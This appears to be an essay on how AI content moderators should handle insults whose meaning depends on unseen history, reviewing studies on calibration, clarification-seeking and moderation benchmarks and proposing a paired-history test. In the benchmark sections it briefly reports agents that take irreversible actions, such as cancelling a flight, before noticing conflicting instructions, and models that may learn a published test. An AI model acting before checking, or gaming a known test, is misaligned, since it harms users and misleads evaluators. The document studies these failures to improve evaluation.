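*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a model's limited knowledge of its context among the main causes of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gives limited contextual understanding as one reason to keep people able to monitor and correct its models. For an AI moderator, this favours actions that people can inspect and reverse. It doesn't require sending every doubtful insult to a human reviewer, who may have no more context than the model.

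A platform can't assume that its moderator will follow Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Can one scale hold all the costs?

The decision rule measures a target's fear and a friend's annoyance on the same scale, though many people would object that they are different kinds of harm. There is no obvious way to weigh a ruined joke against a month of dread, and choosing a ratio of 4 to 1 may make a moral judgement look more precise than it is.

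A platform's removal threshold implies a comparison between false alarms and misses, even if the platform never writes it down. Suppose it removes every message with a harassment probability above 0.9 and leaves up the rest. By the formula F/(F + M), where F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a miss, it treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. Few platforms would defend that ratio if someone stated it openly. If a platform writes down how bad it considers each error, people can at least argue about those judgments.

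People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on exactly how bad each mistake is. Suppose one person thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is ten times as bad. If asking a question is 0.2 times as bad as a false alarm and the answer is always true, the first person would ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.80, and the second when it is between 0.02 and 0.80. Both would therefore ask whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.80.

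When targets' answers are unreliable, it matters more how bad each person considers each outcome. If 30% of harassed targets say "it's fine", the first person would ask when p is between 0.14 and 0.50, and the second when p is between 0.03 and 0.20. Both would now ask only between 0.14 and 0.20. At p = 0.3, the first would ask and the second would remove the message immediately.

The objection is more convincing when it concerns who is harmed. The total harm can look acceptable even if nearly all the false alarms fall on one group whose humour the model misclassifies, while other people get the protection. A platform should therefore compare error rates between groups as well as adding up the harm. It can also set limits that no calculation may override, such as never permanently banning someone before they have had a chance to reply, and use estimates of total harm to guide decisions within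 those limits.

### Does abstaining favour the aggressor?

The persecutor has already sent the insult, so if the moderator does nothing, the persecutor gets what they wanted. On this view, abstaining is a decision in the persecutor's favour, and the moderator is wrong to call it neutral.

The rule partly accounts for this by assigning an expected loss of 4p to leaving a message up. However, it judges one message at a time, which a persecutor can exploit. Suppose each insult in a series has a 4% chance of being harassment. Leaving one up has an expected loss of 0.16, less than the 0.2 loss for asking a question, so the moderator never asks. If ten more insults are likely to follow, leaving them all up has an expected loss of 1.6.

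Asking once about the whole relationship could lead to a much lower expected loss. If the answer is true and applies to all ten messages, the loss is 0.2. Even if 30% of harassed targets say "it's fine", the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.6, or 0.68. A moderator that predicts more insults should therefore ask earlier than it would about a single message.

Acting can also favour an aggressor, since the moderator may punish someone whom a rival baited into a rude reply. Which side benefits from inaction depends on what happened earlier, which the moderator may not know.

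To check whether abstaining keeps helping the same senders, a platform could record the sender and target each time the moderator leaves a doubtful message up, then look for senders who appear repeatedly with different targets. This pattern makes it more worthwhile to ask the next target about the message, although the sender may just have many friends who enjoy being insulted.

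## Asking people, looking up records and mild steps

A moderator that decides to ask about the message "you're useless, never come back" must then choose whom to ask. Four kinds of people may know something that isn't in the visible record.

| Person asked | What they know | Why they might mislead | What the question may cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target, in private | Whether the messages are welcome, and much of the history | Fear, loyalty, embarrassment or a grudge | Retaliation if the sender finds out, or a spoiled joke |
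| The sender | What they meant, and what happened beforehand | To avoid a penalty | A persecutor learns that someone has noticed |
| A human moderator who knows the group | Friendships, old quarrels and customs | Friendship with one side | Private trouble reaches someone the target plays with |
| The group | Its customs, and what members saw | Loyalty to a popular member, or fear of being next | Public embarrassment or a pile-on |

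The moderator should usually ask the target first. The target knows whether they want the messages to stop, and the moderator can act on that without deciding what the sender meant.

The moderator gains little by asking the sender about motives, since nearly everyone who teases says they were joking. But the sender may know facts that the moderator can check. In the quarrel, only the sender has a reason to mention that the target mocked their stammer. In the persecution, though, questioning the sender would alert them, and they would probably guess that the target had complained. The moderator should therefore hear from the target before it contacts the sender.

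A volunteer who has run the server for years may recognise the friends' routine, but may also be biased by a long friendship with the captain. The moderator can ask the volunteer "How long have these two played together?" without revealing that anyone complained.

The group is most useful as a source on its own customs. The moderator could use a general survey to ask whether members tell each other to quit as a joke, and nobody would feel accused. If the moderator asked the channel whether one member was harassing another, the answer would depend heavily on which of them was more popular.

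A model may also give reported opinions too much weight. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether adding a single sentence to people's accounts of personal disputes changed language models' verdicts. Sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" changed 11.6% of verdicts, and sentences reporting that others approved changed 9.1%. But irrelevant details, such as a remark about warm weather, changed 8.1%, so most of this effect may be general instability rather than deference to others' opinions.

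### A good question and a bad one

Suppose the moderator writes privately to the target. It could ask either of these:

- **Good:** "Do you want to keep getting messages like 'never come back' from this player?"
- **Bad:** "They were only joking, right?"

The friend would say yes to both questions. The persecuted player might say no to the good question but yes to the bad one, because agreeing is the easiest way to end the conversation, and then the bad question would get the same answer in both cases. The bad question also requires the target to guess the sender's intentions, while the good one is about something the target knows directly. A "no" to the good question would also help the hurt friend, whose teammates really are joking.

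Neither question would reveal the mockery of the stammer in the quarrel. To learn about that, the moderator could ask the sender, "What happened between you two earlier that evening?" It should avoid "Why did you insult them?", which assumes that the quarrel began with the insult.

Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a system to write questions whose possible answers would change a moral judgement. For each question, one model generated an answer that supported the initial judgement and another that weakened it. A second model, Delphi, judged the situation with each answer added, and the system received a higher reward when the two judgements were further apart. If someone offers a cup of coffee, for example, "Who did you offer it to?" is a much more useful question than "When did you offer it?" because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler.

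The researchers told the people who wrote their training questions to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, because these can be leading. The good question above is yes-or-no, which makes it quick to answer, but it doesn't hint at the answer the moderator expects. The target should also be able to choose "I'd rather not say" without consequences.

The dating app Tinder already asks recipients "Does this bother you?" when its software flags a message as possibly offensive, and a "yes" leads to an option to report the sender, according to Inverse's *Tinder enlists AI to combat harassment*. Tinder said that reports of inappropriate messages rose by 46%. This suggests that the question makes people more willing to report, but the company also called the period its busiest year yet, so some of the increase may come from more people using the app. The figure also doesn't show how many of the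 extra reports were about harassment.

If a moderator asks the target about a message, a sender who sees the question on the target's screen can guess that the moderator is suspicious. A platform could also send the question after a random sample of ordinary messages, so that the sender couldn't infer much from it. That would protect frightened targets, but it would interrupt many people who had no problem.

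### Do language models ask when they should?

People often judge disputes without asking for more information. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", users describe a conflict and commenters decide who was at fault. Commenters can answer "INFO" if they need to know more, but *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that only 4.49% of verdict comments did so. Some commenters may not have asked because someone else already had.

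Language models also tend not to ask for missing information. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), reasoning models given maths problems with missing information asked for it only about 25% of the time. Telling them to ask raised this to about 50%, and their accuracy rose from about 40% to 65%. When they did ask, they usually asked for the right information.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether models recognise ambiguous questions and whether they ask for clarification. They gave 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from older generations, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

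Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models even less likely to ask. The researchers suggest the models treated the passages as a sign that the question could be answered. A moderator could make the same mistake with a long chat log that doesn't include the voice call.

Newer models do better when they can explore a task before asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed essential information from 300 programming and database tasks and let models request it from a simulated person. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. Models that couldn't ask completed almost none, so asking helped a lot but recovered less than half of the lost performance.

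Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. A moderator may therefore need to look at the records before it can tell what to ask.

The most recent of these studies, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), also tested whether models ask about the facts that matter. It used 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, and many of those had a "twin", a similar fact about another object that made no difference. For example, one vehicle's early return time might change the route while another's would not.

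When four current models had to ask for the missing facts, their first plans couldn't be carried out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they were given every fact. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, only slightly better than if they had asked indiscriminately. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

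The researchers also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. Their replies averaged only 24 characters, excluding spaces and punctuation. When the model proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact it needed to correct the plan. These people had no reason to hide anything, so a moderator should expect even shorter and less complete answers from players who are busy, embarrassed or afraid.

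Partial evidence can also make a model less likely to ask. *Asking but Missing* (2026) tested models on requests for data and found that, for most of the gaps they failed to ask about, the input contained some relevant evidence. In moderation, a "lol" is partial evidence that the target took the message as a joke, so a model may not ask whether they did.

Training can help models notice missing information and ask for it. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, replaced information about how good or bad the outcomes would be with irrelevant text. Through training, models learned to recognise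 when they didn't have enough information to justify an action.

These studies show that models ask too few questions, but not how well models would handle the answers, because none of the studies involved a person with a motive to lie about harassment. In the meantime, an operator can require the moderator to write down the missing fact, two plausible answers and what it would do after each, and to ask only if the actions differ.

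### What records can show

Looking up records has a big advantage over asking people, because it doesn't warn the sender or interrupt a joke between friends. The hard part is deciding which records are relevant.

In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) discussed this kind of context with 18 people in four workshops. The participants were design researchers, experts on online abuse, community moderators and people who had sent toxic messages they later regretted. They imagined a phone keyboard that would warn users before they sent something toxic.

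One expert said that calling a friend a "bitch" wouldn't offend the friend but could hurt a stranger much more. A participant who had sent toxic messages said that a "course of behaviour" suggested more hatred than a single act. Moderators also raised the problem of pile-ons. These opinions come from a small group, but they suggest looking up the relationship, the pattern over time and the number of senders.

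Earlier messages between the pair can show who usually starts the insults, whether the target has ever objected, and whether the target's replies have changed. If the target used to insult the other person back but has written only "lol" for the past month, the moderator has a good reason to ask whether the joke is still welcome.

Reports and blocks show what people did when they wanted contact to stop. If the target blocked the sender in March and unblocked them in April, the two may have made up, or the sender may have pressured the target into it. Blocks from five people who don't know each other suggest a wider problem that no single conversation would reveal.

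Notes on group customs help most when the two people have little history together. A note might say that regulars tell each other to uninstall the game after a loss but don't say it to newcomers. The system in *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) also uses notes, to detect hate speech across cultures. GPT-4o writes a note on the cultural background of each comment, three language models use it to judge the comment, and people decide the cases where the models disagree. If the note is wrong, all three models might agree on the wrong judgement, and no person would check it.

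A group's leaders could also write notes that excuse their own behaviour. Some of Warner and colleagues' participants wanted communities to tell the software which phrases were harmless, but one moderator warned that bad actors would give it false information. Each note should therefore have an author and a date, and members should be able to dispute it privately. A newcomer's complaint should count for more than the captain's note that newcomers enjoy the insults.

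### Privacy, encryption and deleted messages

Reading ten years of messages between two friends to judge one rude joke would be excessive, because the messages may include details about illness, debts and people outside the conversation.

A platform could limit the search to earlier uses of the phrase and the last few exchanges of insults. A separate program could then give the moderator a summary, such as "the target started 14 of the last 30 exchanges and never objected". This would hide most of the private material, though it could also hide a joke that only makes sense in full. A credible threat would justify a wider search than a rude message about a lost match.

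If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the platform can't read them. It has to rely on messages that one person chooses to share, and should let the other person add what came before. Warner and colleagues note that a warning on the sender's own device could also work in encrypted chats, because the device would check the message before sending it. Users might still object to software that reads everything they type.

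A moderator shouldn't assume the worst about a deleted message. The sender may have removed a provocation meant to bait someone, or just an embarrassing typo. If the missing message could change the decision, the moderator should ask about it.

### When an old penalty affects every new judgement

Past penalties can be misleading because they record a moderator's decision, which may have been wrong. Suppose a platform penalised one of the friends by mistake last year. The same joke appears again, and without the penalty the moderator would think it 15% likely to be harassment, which is below the 20% threshold for removal in the earlier example.

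If the moderator doubles the odds of harassment for each past penalty, the estimate rises to 26%. The moderator removes the joke and adds a second penalty. The next identical joke gets an estimate of 41%, and the one after that 59%. The friends haven't changed their behaviour, but the moderator counts each of its mistaken penalties as new evidence of harassment.

To prevent this, the moderator should judge the message before it sees the penalties, and use them afterwards to decide between, say, a reminder and a suspension. The platform should also delete penalties that it reversed on appeal and let old ones expire.

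The objection to this fresh start is that it would benefit harassers, since someone who harassed three people last year is more likely than most to be harassing a fourth. But the moderator can still see the earlier messages and blocks, which are better evidence than a label calling the sender a harasser, and it can check whether the sender is doing the same thing again.

### Prompts before sending

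Some steps need much less certainty because they don't remove anything or publicly accuse anyone. One is to ask the sender to reconsider before sending the message.

Twitter tested this in early 2021, and *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the results. The experiment covered 219,052 users who had written an English reply that an algorithm classified as offensive. For six weeks, half of them saw a prompt, up to twice a day, that let them edit such a reply, delete it or send it anyway. The other half saw no prompt.

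Users who saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, averaging 5.80 per person compared with 6.20. Their total number of replies did not fall significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from replying. After a prompt, users sent 69% of the tweets unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%.

Of 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 18 cases, the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The experiment used the same algorithm to trigger prompts and to count offensive replies, so some of the 6.4% reduction may come from disguised words that the algorithm missed.

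The prompts also became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of tweets the first time they saw a prompt, and a smaller share after that. Still, people who had seen prompts were less likely to write further offensive replies, and their prompted tweets attracted slightly fewer offensive answers from others (2.9% of answers, compared with 3.1%). All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, but the experiment was large and randomised, so it is good evidence of a small effect.

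Tinder introduced a similar prompt, "Are you sure?", and said it reduced potentially offensive language by 10% in early testing, according to Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021). Most people who match on a dating app are strangers, so the result may not apply to old friends.

A prompt would add one extra tap for the two friends, and they would soon learn to ignore it. It would probably do little to stop the persecutor, who has had a month to reconsider. A prompt suits the quarrel better, because the sender is angry and might calm down. But Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that someone replying in self-defence may see the prompt as unfair, and the sender in the quarrel might reasonably object that nothing interrupted the mockery on the voice call.

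Participants in Warner and colleagues' study worried that some people would enjoy the warnings. If the keyboard displayed a toxicity percentage, users might compete for the highest score or share screenshots. Others might switch to voice notes to avoid the check. The researchers therefore suggest a simple warning that has no score and uses a milder word, such as "inappropriate".

They also point out that a warning can change what a message communicates. If both people know the app warns senders, the target may assume the sender saw a warning and decided to hurt them anyway. This could make an insult more painful, even though the target never sees the warning.

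### Replies from bystander bots

A moderator can also reply to an insult. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, published in June 2026, tested this on Reddit from November 2019 to April 2020. The researchers used software to identify 26,298 users who had posted personal insults, and assigned 2,955 of them to receive one public reply from a bot.

The bot chose at random from 35 replies the researchers had written. These used seven strategies, including apologising, confronting the user, posting a meme and showing appreciation. One appreciative reply was "I love this sub when we stay friendly." The researchers counted each user's insults over the following week.

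Overall, the replies didn't make people less likely to post another insult. Users who received no reply posted an average of 1.14 insults that week, while the averages for the seven strategies ranged from 1.17 to 1.28. These averages don't account for differences in how often users had insulted people before.

The researchers' statistical model does account for this, and suggests that the bots reduced the number of insults only among people who had insulted others often. It estimates that the replies helped only when insults had made up at least about 5% of a user's comments in the previous month. Even among these users, the share of comments that were insults did not fall, so they may just have commented less.

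The paper calls appreciation the best strategy, but the evidence is mixed. Appreciative replies seemed to reduce insults from frequent insulters but increase them from occasional ones. Only 269 people received one, and the researchers say their study wasn't designed to test individual strategies. The paper's conclusion that bots "can effectively reduce" insults is therefore too strong, at least for ordinary users.

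The experiment also left out cases like the friends'. During a pilot, the researchers noticed that teasing was normal in some communities and decided not to use the bot in forums about gaming, sports, mental health or men's rights. Publicly asking "Why so many insults?" might embarrass two friends and ruin their joke. In the persecution case, the question would at least show the target that someone had noticed the insult, but it could also draw attention to them.

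### Blocking tools and general reminders

Offering blocking tools privately is less intrusive than replying in public. After a match, the platform could show the target a private message explaining how to mute or block another player without notifying them. A target who was joking with a friend would ignore it, while one who was being persecuted could use it immediately or weeks later without explaining anything to the moderator.

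The offer shouldn't be the moderator's only response to repeated insults, because it leaves the target to deal with the problem. Blocking also wouldn't stop the persecutor from opening new accounts or telling other players to shun the target.

A moderator needs even less certainty to post a general reminder, because it applies to everyone. Katsaros and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Matias, which found that posting the rules on Reddit's science forum made new members more likely to follow them. A reminder works best at a regular time, such as before a match, because if it appears seconds after an insult, everyone will know whom it is about.

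The wording of a reminder can also make it easier for people to object. On the captain's team, a reminder to "be respectful" might achieve nothing, because the captain thinks the insults are welcoming. A reminder that anyone can ask to be left out of the insults would give the newcomer a polite way to refuse, and the captain a chance to stop before anyone files a complaint.

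## Testing whether a model knows when it lacks context

A moderator can only choose sensibly between acting and asking if it can detect when the record is not enough to decide the case. Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this, because a model that is certain about every insult may get as many verdicts right as one whose confidence drops when it is guessing. To distinguish them, a tester has to look at how confident each model was, or at how it responds when the history is removed.

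### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a tester collects a hundred exchanges with the same two lines, "you're useless, never come back" and "lol". The history is hostile in 30 of them and friendly in 70. The tester hides the histories and asks the model how likely each message is to be harassment. The exchanges now look identical, so the model should answer 0.30 every time.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The tester groups the answers by the probability the model gave, then compares each group's average probability with the share of its messages that were harassment. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight. If 30% of the messages are harassment, a model that always gives a probability of 0.90 has a calibration error of 0.60.

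The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with harassment counted as 1 and a harmless message as 0. Lower is better. If the model always states the probability q, its score is:

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

| Stated probability | Calibration error | Brier score | What the moderator would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Leave the message up |
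| 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | Ask the target |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 | Remove the message |

(The last column uses the earlier example's costs, with 30% of harassed targets saying "it's fine".)

The score of 0.21 comes from the missing history, so a model that saw the histories and judged them perfectly would score 0. The Brier score also penalises overconfidence fairly lightly. Stating 0.05 instead of 0.30 adds only 0.06 to the score, although a moderator that acted on that estimate would leave up all 30 hostile messages without asking anyone. A tester should therefore score what the model does as well as the probability it states.

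Good calibration isn't enough either. If 30% of the messages in a test are harassment, a model that gives every message a 0.30 probability of being harassment, including death threats and "good game", has a calibration error of zero.

A risk-coverage curve shows whether the model tends to be less confident in the verdicts it gets wrong. The tester ranks the verdicts by confidence, keeps only the most confident ones, and plots their error rate (risk) against the share kept (coverage). If confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls. The curve would be flat for the hundred identical exchanges, because the model has no basis for being more confident about one than another.

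### Seven benchmarks and overconfident models

*Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark by Hu, applied measures like these to content moderation. It combines seven existing datasets on subjects such as harmful requests to chatbots, immoral acts and hostile statements about social groups. Each dataset supplies about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The models had to flag or pass each item and give a confidence level.

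Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo also had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, so a platform that chose its moderator by calibration alone would have picked the one that missed the most harm.

The six general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. Hu corrected much of this overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every answer by one number fitted on separate items. For Mistral-7B the number was 5.7, which turns a stated 99% into about 69%. The correction cut calibration error to between about a sixth and a third of its original size, but it did not change any verdicts or the ranking by confidence.

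A correction fitted on these items also wouldn't transfer directly to a chat. Half of the items are harmful, so a calibrated 69% means the evidence favours harm by about 2.2 to 1. If only one message in a hundred is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 2%. A platform has to calibrate its moderator on messages with the same proportion of harm as its own chats.

The next table shows each model's error rate as it handles fewer items and passes its least confident verdicts to people.

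| Model | All items | Most confident 80% | Most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |
| Average | 26% | 21% | 15% |

Passing on half the items cut the model's average error rate from 26% to 15%, counting only the items it kept. Its error rate on the other half would have been about 37%, so the overall result improves only if reviewers do better than that. They probably would on a request for bomb-making instructions, but they might not on two lines of chat whose meaning depends on a voice call.

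Five of the six general-purpose models and the four specialised moderation models that Hu tested have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger current models may be better calibrated. The more important limitation for unseen history is that none of the items was designed to leave out history. A model's low confidence could come from borderline wording or an unclear rule, and the benchmark can't show whether the model would notice missing facts.

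Some mistakes also depended on the question's format. The models chose (A) to flag or (B) to pass. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's false alarms on the moral-judgement items rose from 3% to 73%, and its misses fell from 80% to 2%. A tester should run every item with the options in both orders, or a preference for one letter could look like leniency.

### Jokes, quotations and requests for more information

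In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (September 2026), Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested whether models can apply one rule at a time. They used separate rules against offensive wording, hostile intent and usable instructions for causing harm. The wording rule told models to ignore mild, joking or quoted bad language unless it was severe, repeated or dominant.

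The models often flagged such language anyway. They were also poor at finding hostile intent in news comments. GPT-5.2 caught 33% of the comments that broke the intent rule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 25%. A moderator with both weaknesses would tend to remove insults between friends while leaving up politely worded insults from a persecutor.

The labels this study treats as correct are approximate. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as offensive wording and the writer's approval of harm, and a formula turned the scores into labels. When five people checked 200 examples, their majority verdict matched the labels 82% of the time for wording and 84% for intent, so some of the models' apparent errors are open to dispute.

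The study's method of scoring pairs is useful even if one disputes the labels. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the same text under two rules and counted a success only if both verdicts were right. On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 59% of texts when the intent and instruction rules required the same verdict, but on only 17% when they required different ones. A model that reacts to alarming words and ignores the rule can do well on each rule separately, but it gets at least one verdict wrong when the right answers differ.

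Models sometimes detect that they need more information, but whether they report it can depend on the prompt. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) describe their entry in a competition to find German tweets that may break the laws against insult and defamation. They tried 28 prompt set-ups on each of four open models, which had to answer "True" or "False". Gemma-4 26B failed to give a usable answer 657 times, 648 of them with the same set-up.

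That set-up split the legal test into six questions and gave no worked examples. The first question was whether the tweet targeted a person or a specific group. For about a fifth of the 3,263 tweets, Gemma replied that it needed more information, since a word like "they" doesn't establish who the target is. When the prompt included examples with definite answers, Gemma was far more likely to give a definite answer itself, though the tweets were just as ambiguous.

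Gnadt and colleagues left these replies out of their scores, and the competition had no "undecided" label, so a sensible request for context counted the same as a garbled answer. Operators who include worked examples in a moderator's prompt should therefore end some of them with a question. Otherwise, the examples may teach the model never to ask.

### A benchmark of context and confidence

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tests both context and confidence. It evaluates two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice and a confidence score without writing any text. The context was a community's written rules and the five most similar messages that moderators had already judged, rather than the history between two people.

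These past decisions helped one model but not another. In six large Reddit communities, Jev identified the right outcome for 52.7% of comments with only the rules and 65.1% with past decisions as well, while Laya's score fell from 38.1% to 36.7%. Past decisions can show a model how a community treats a phrase like "never come back", but not whether these two players are friends. If moderators removed the phrase in five earlier cases, those removals could even mislead the model about a sixth pair of players.

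Mazzoni and Failla also checked how often the models were right when they reported a confidence of at least 0.8:

| Model and task | Correct overall | Share of decisions at 0.8 or above | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Jev, Reddit test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Laya, Bluesky posts | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

A score of 0.8 meant something different in each row, so a platform can't copy a confidence threshold from another model or task. Laya's confident decisions on Bluesky posts were slightly less accurate than its decisions in general, so sending only its unsure cases to people would have been worse than choosing cases at random.

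### A proposed test with paired histories

None of these benchmarks tests a model on the same exchange with different histories. The following test is a proposal that nobody has run in this form. Each set starts with one visible exchange, such as "never come back" and "lol", and the model judges several versions of it separately.

| Version | What the model receives besides the exchange | Right response |
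|---|---|---|
| Friendly | A log in which both players start rounds of insults and keep arranging the next game | Leave the message up |
| Hostile | A log in which the target asks the sender to stop, blocks them and meets them again under a new name | Act |
| Withheld | Nothing | Ask |
| Irrelevant | A log about match times and headsets | Ask |

The friendly and hostile logs should be the same length and contain about the same number of swear words and uses of "you". Otherwise a model could pass by counting swear words. The irrelevant log tests whether a long but uninformative record makes the model less likely to ask, as extra passages did in Su and Cardie's experiment.

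*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) is a partial precedent. It gave models identical jokes in four settings: with no context, between casual friends, from a boss to a subordinate, and from a subordinate to a boss. The models had to reply in character as the listener. The proposed test would replace the relationship label with a record of what the two people had done.

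The tester would first score whether the verdict changes when it should. If a model puts the chance of harassment at 0.85 with the hostile log and 0.10 with the friendly one, the history has changed its estimate by 0.75. A model that gives 0.60 and 0.55 has barely used the history. Models also vary from run to run. When Yue had Claude Haiku label the same comments again, 2.4% of its flags changed. The tester should therefore run each version more than once and subtract the variation that occurs when the log stays the same.

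Scoring the change in verdict separately matters because a model can match people's verdicts without matching how context alters them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas and then altered one detail, such as by making a stranger a relative. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, but when the stranger became a relative, the shifts in its verdicts correlated with people's at only 0.28. A weaker model agreed on just 35% of the originals but followed people's shifts better when the altered detail concerned consequences or suffering.

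The tester would then score what the model does without a useful history. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a study of factual questions, offers a rule that adapts well to moderation. Under this rule, a model should seek clarification if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give, and abstain if it can't give a reliable answer under any reading. A moderator should similarly ask if two plausible histories call for different verdicts and someone could say which is true. If it can't reach anyone who knows, it should abstain. The tester must therefore state in the prompt whether the model may contact the players.

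When the model asks a question, the tester should supply an answer and check whether it affects the verdict, because a question that never does only delays the decision. If a simulated target replies, "Yes, I want it to stop", the model should act. In some test sets, a target who is being harassed should reply, "It's fine". A model that then leaves the message up may have made the best decision available, so the tester should report these cases separately from the model's mistakes.

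The test also needs control items whose right answer doesn't depend on the log. A message such as "I'm outside your house with a knife" requires immediate action, and "good game" requires none. The tester can use these items to check whether a model trained to ask about insults has become slow to respond to danger, and should therefore record the order of the model's steps.

Finally, the tester should state in the prompt how common hostile histories are in the test, so that the model isn't penalised for lacking information it had no way to get. If 30% of the hidden histories are hostile but the true rate in the game is 1%, a model that answers 0.01 is right about the game but gets a Brier score of 0.29 on the test.

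### Models that ask about everything

A model could do well on the cases where the history is withheld by asking about every message. Other simple strategies would also get some answers right, as the table shows.

| Strategy | Friendly | Hostile | Withheld | Irrelevant | Threat | "Good game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything up | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Remove everything | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
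| Ask about everything | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ask if there is no log, otherwise toss a coin | Right half the time | Right half the time | Right | Wrong | Right half the time | Right half the time |

The remedy is to give credit only when the model answers every version in a set correctly. None of these strategies can then score above zero. Without the irrelevant log, each set would have only three versions, and the last strategy would pass a quarter of the sets by guessing correctly twice.

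Complete sets are also a much harder standard for an honest model. Suppose a model is right on 90% of friendly versions, 80% of hostile ones and 40% of withheld ones. Its average is 70%, but it can complete at most 40% of the sets, and about 29% if its successes on the three versions are independent.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of scoring for AI agents that book travel, manage files and send messages. Each of its 263 pairs of tasks has one version that the agent should carry out and another in which a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random would score at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right on 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%.

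Some agents acted before recognising the problem. One might cancel a flight, then find that the rebooking instructions contradict each other and explain that it can't continue. Liu and colleagues caught this by checking the log of actions as well as the agent's final message. A moderation test needs the same check, because a model could ban the sender and only then acknowledge how little it knew.

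Asking a model whether a case is ambiguous isn't a good substitute for watching what it does. When Su and Cardie's models had to look for ambiguity, many of them labelled clear questions ambiguous too. A platform that asked users about every case such a model called unclear could interrupt many conversations between friends. GPT-4 made the opposite error, correctly identifying around 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

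Models may also learn a published test. Liu and colleagues generate their tasks automatically so they can make new ones. Three annotators judged 94–98% of a sample to be well designed. A tester could generate new chat histories the same way, but people should check that the friendly ones sound like real friends rather than a model's imitation of banter.

### Who decides whether a history was hostile?

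When a test uses invented histories, the writer knows the right answers. But an invented persecutor may be easier to recognise than a real one, because the writer will include the signs that everyone expects. A model that passes should therefore also be tested on real histories, although someone will have to decide what the right answers are.

Outsiders are the cheapest source of labels, but their labels measure what outsiders can agree on, which may be very little, as the low kappa of 0.112 in Lu and colleagues' Instagram study suggests. If the labellers see only the two lines, their majority verdict is a guess, and a model that makes the same guess is scored as correct. Adding labellers would make the majority verdict more stable, but they still wouldn't know whether the players were friends.

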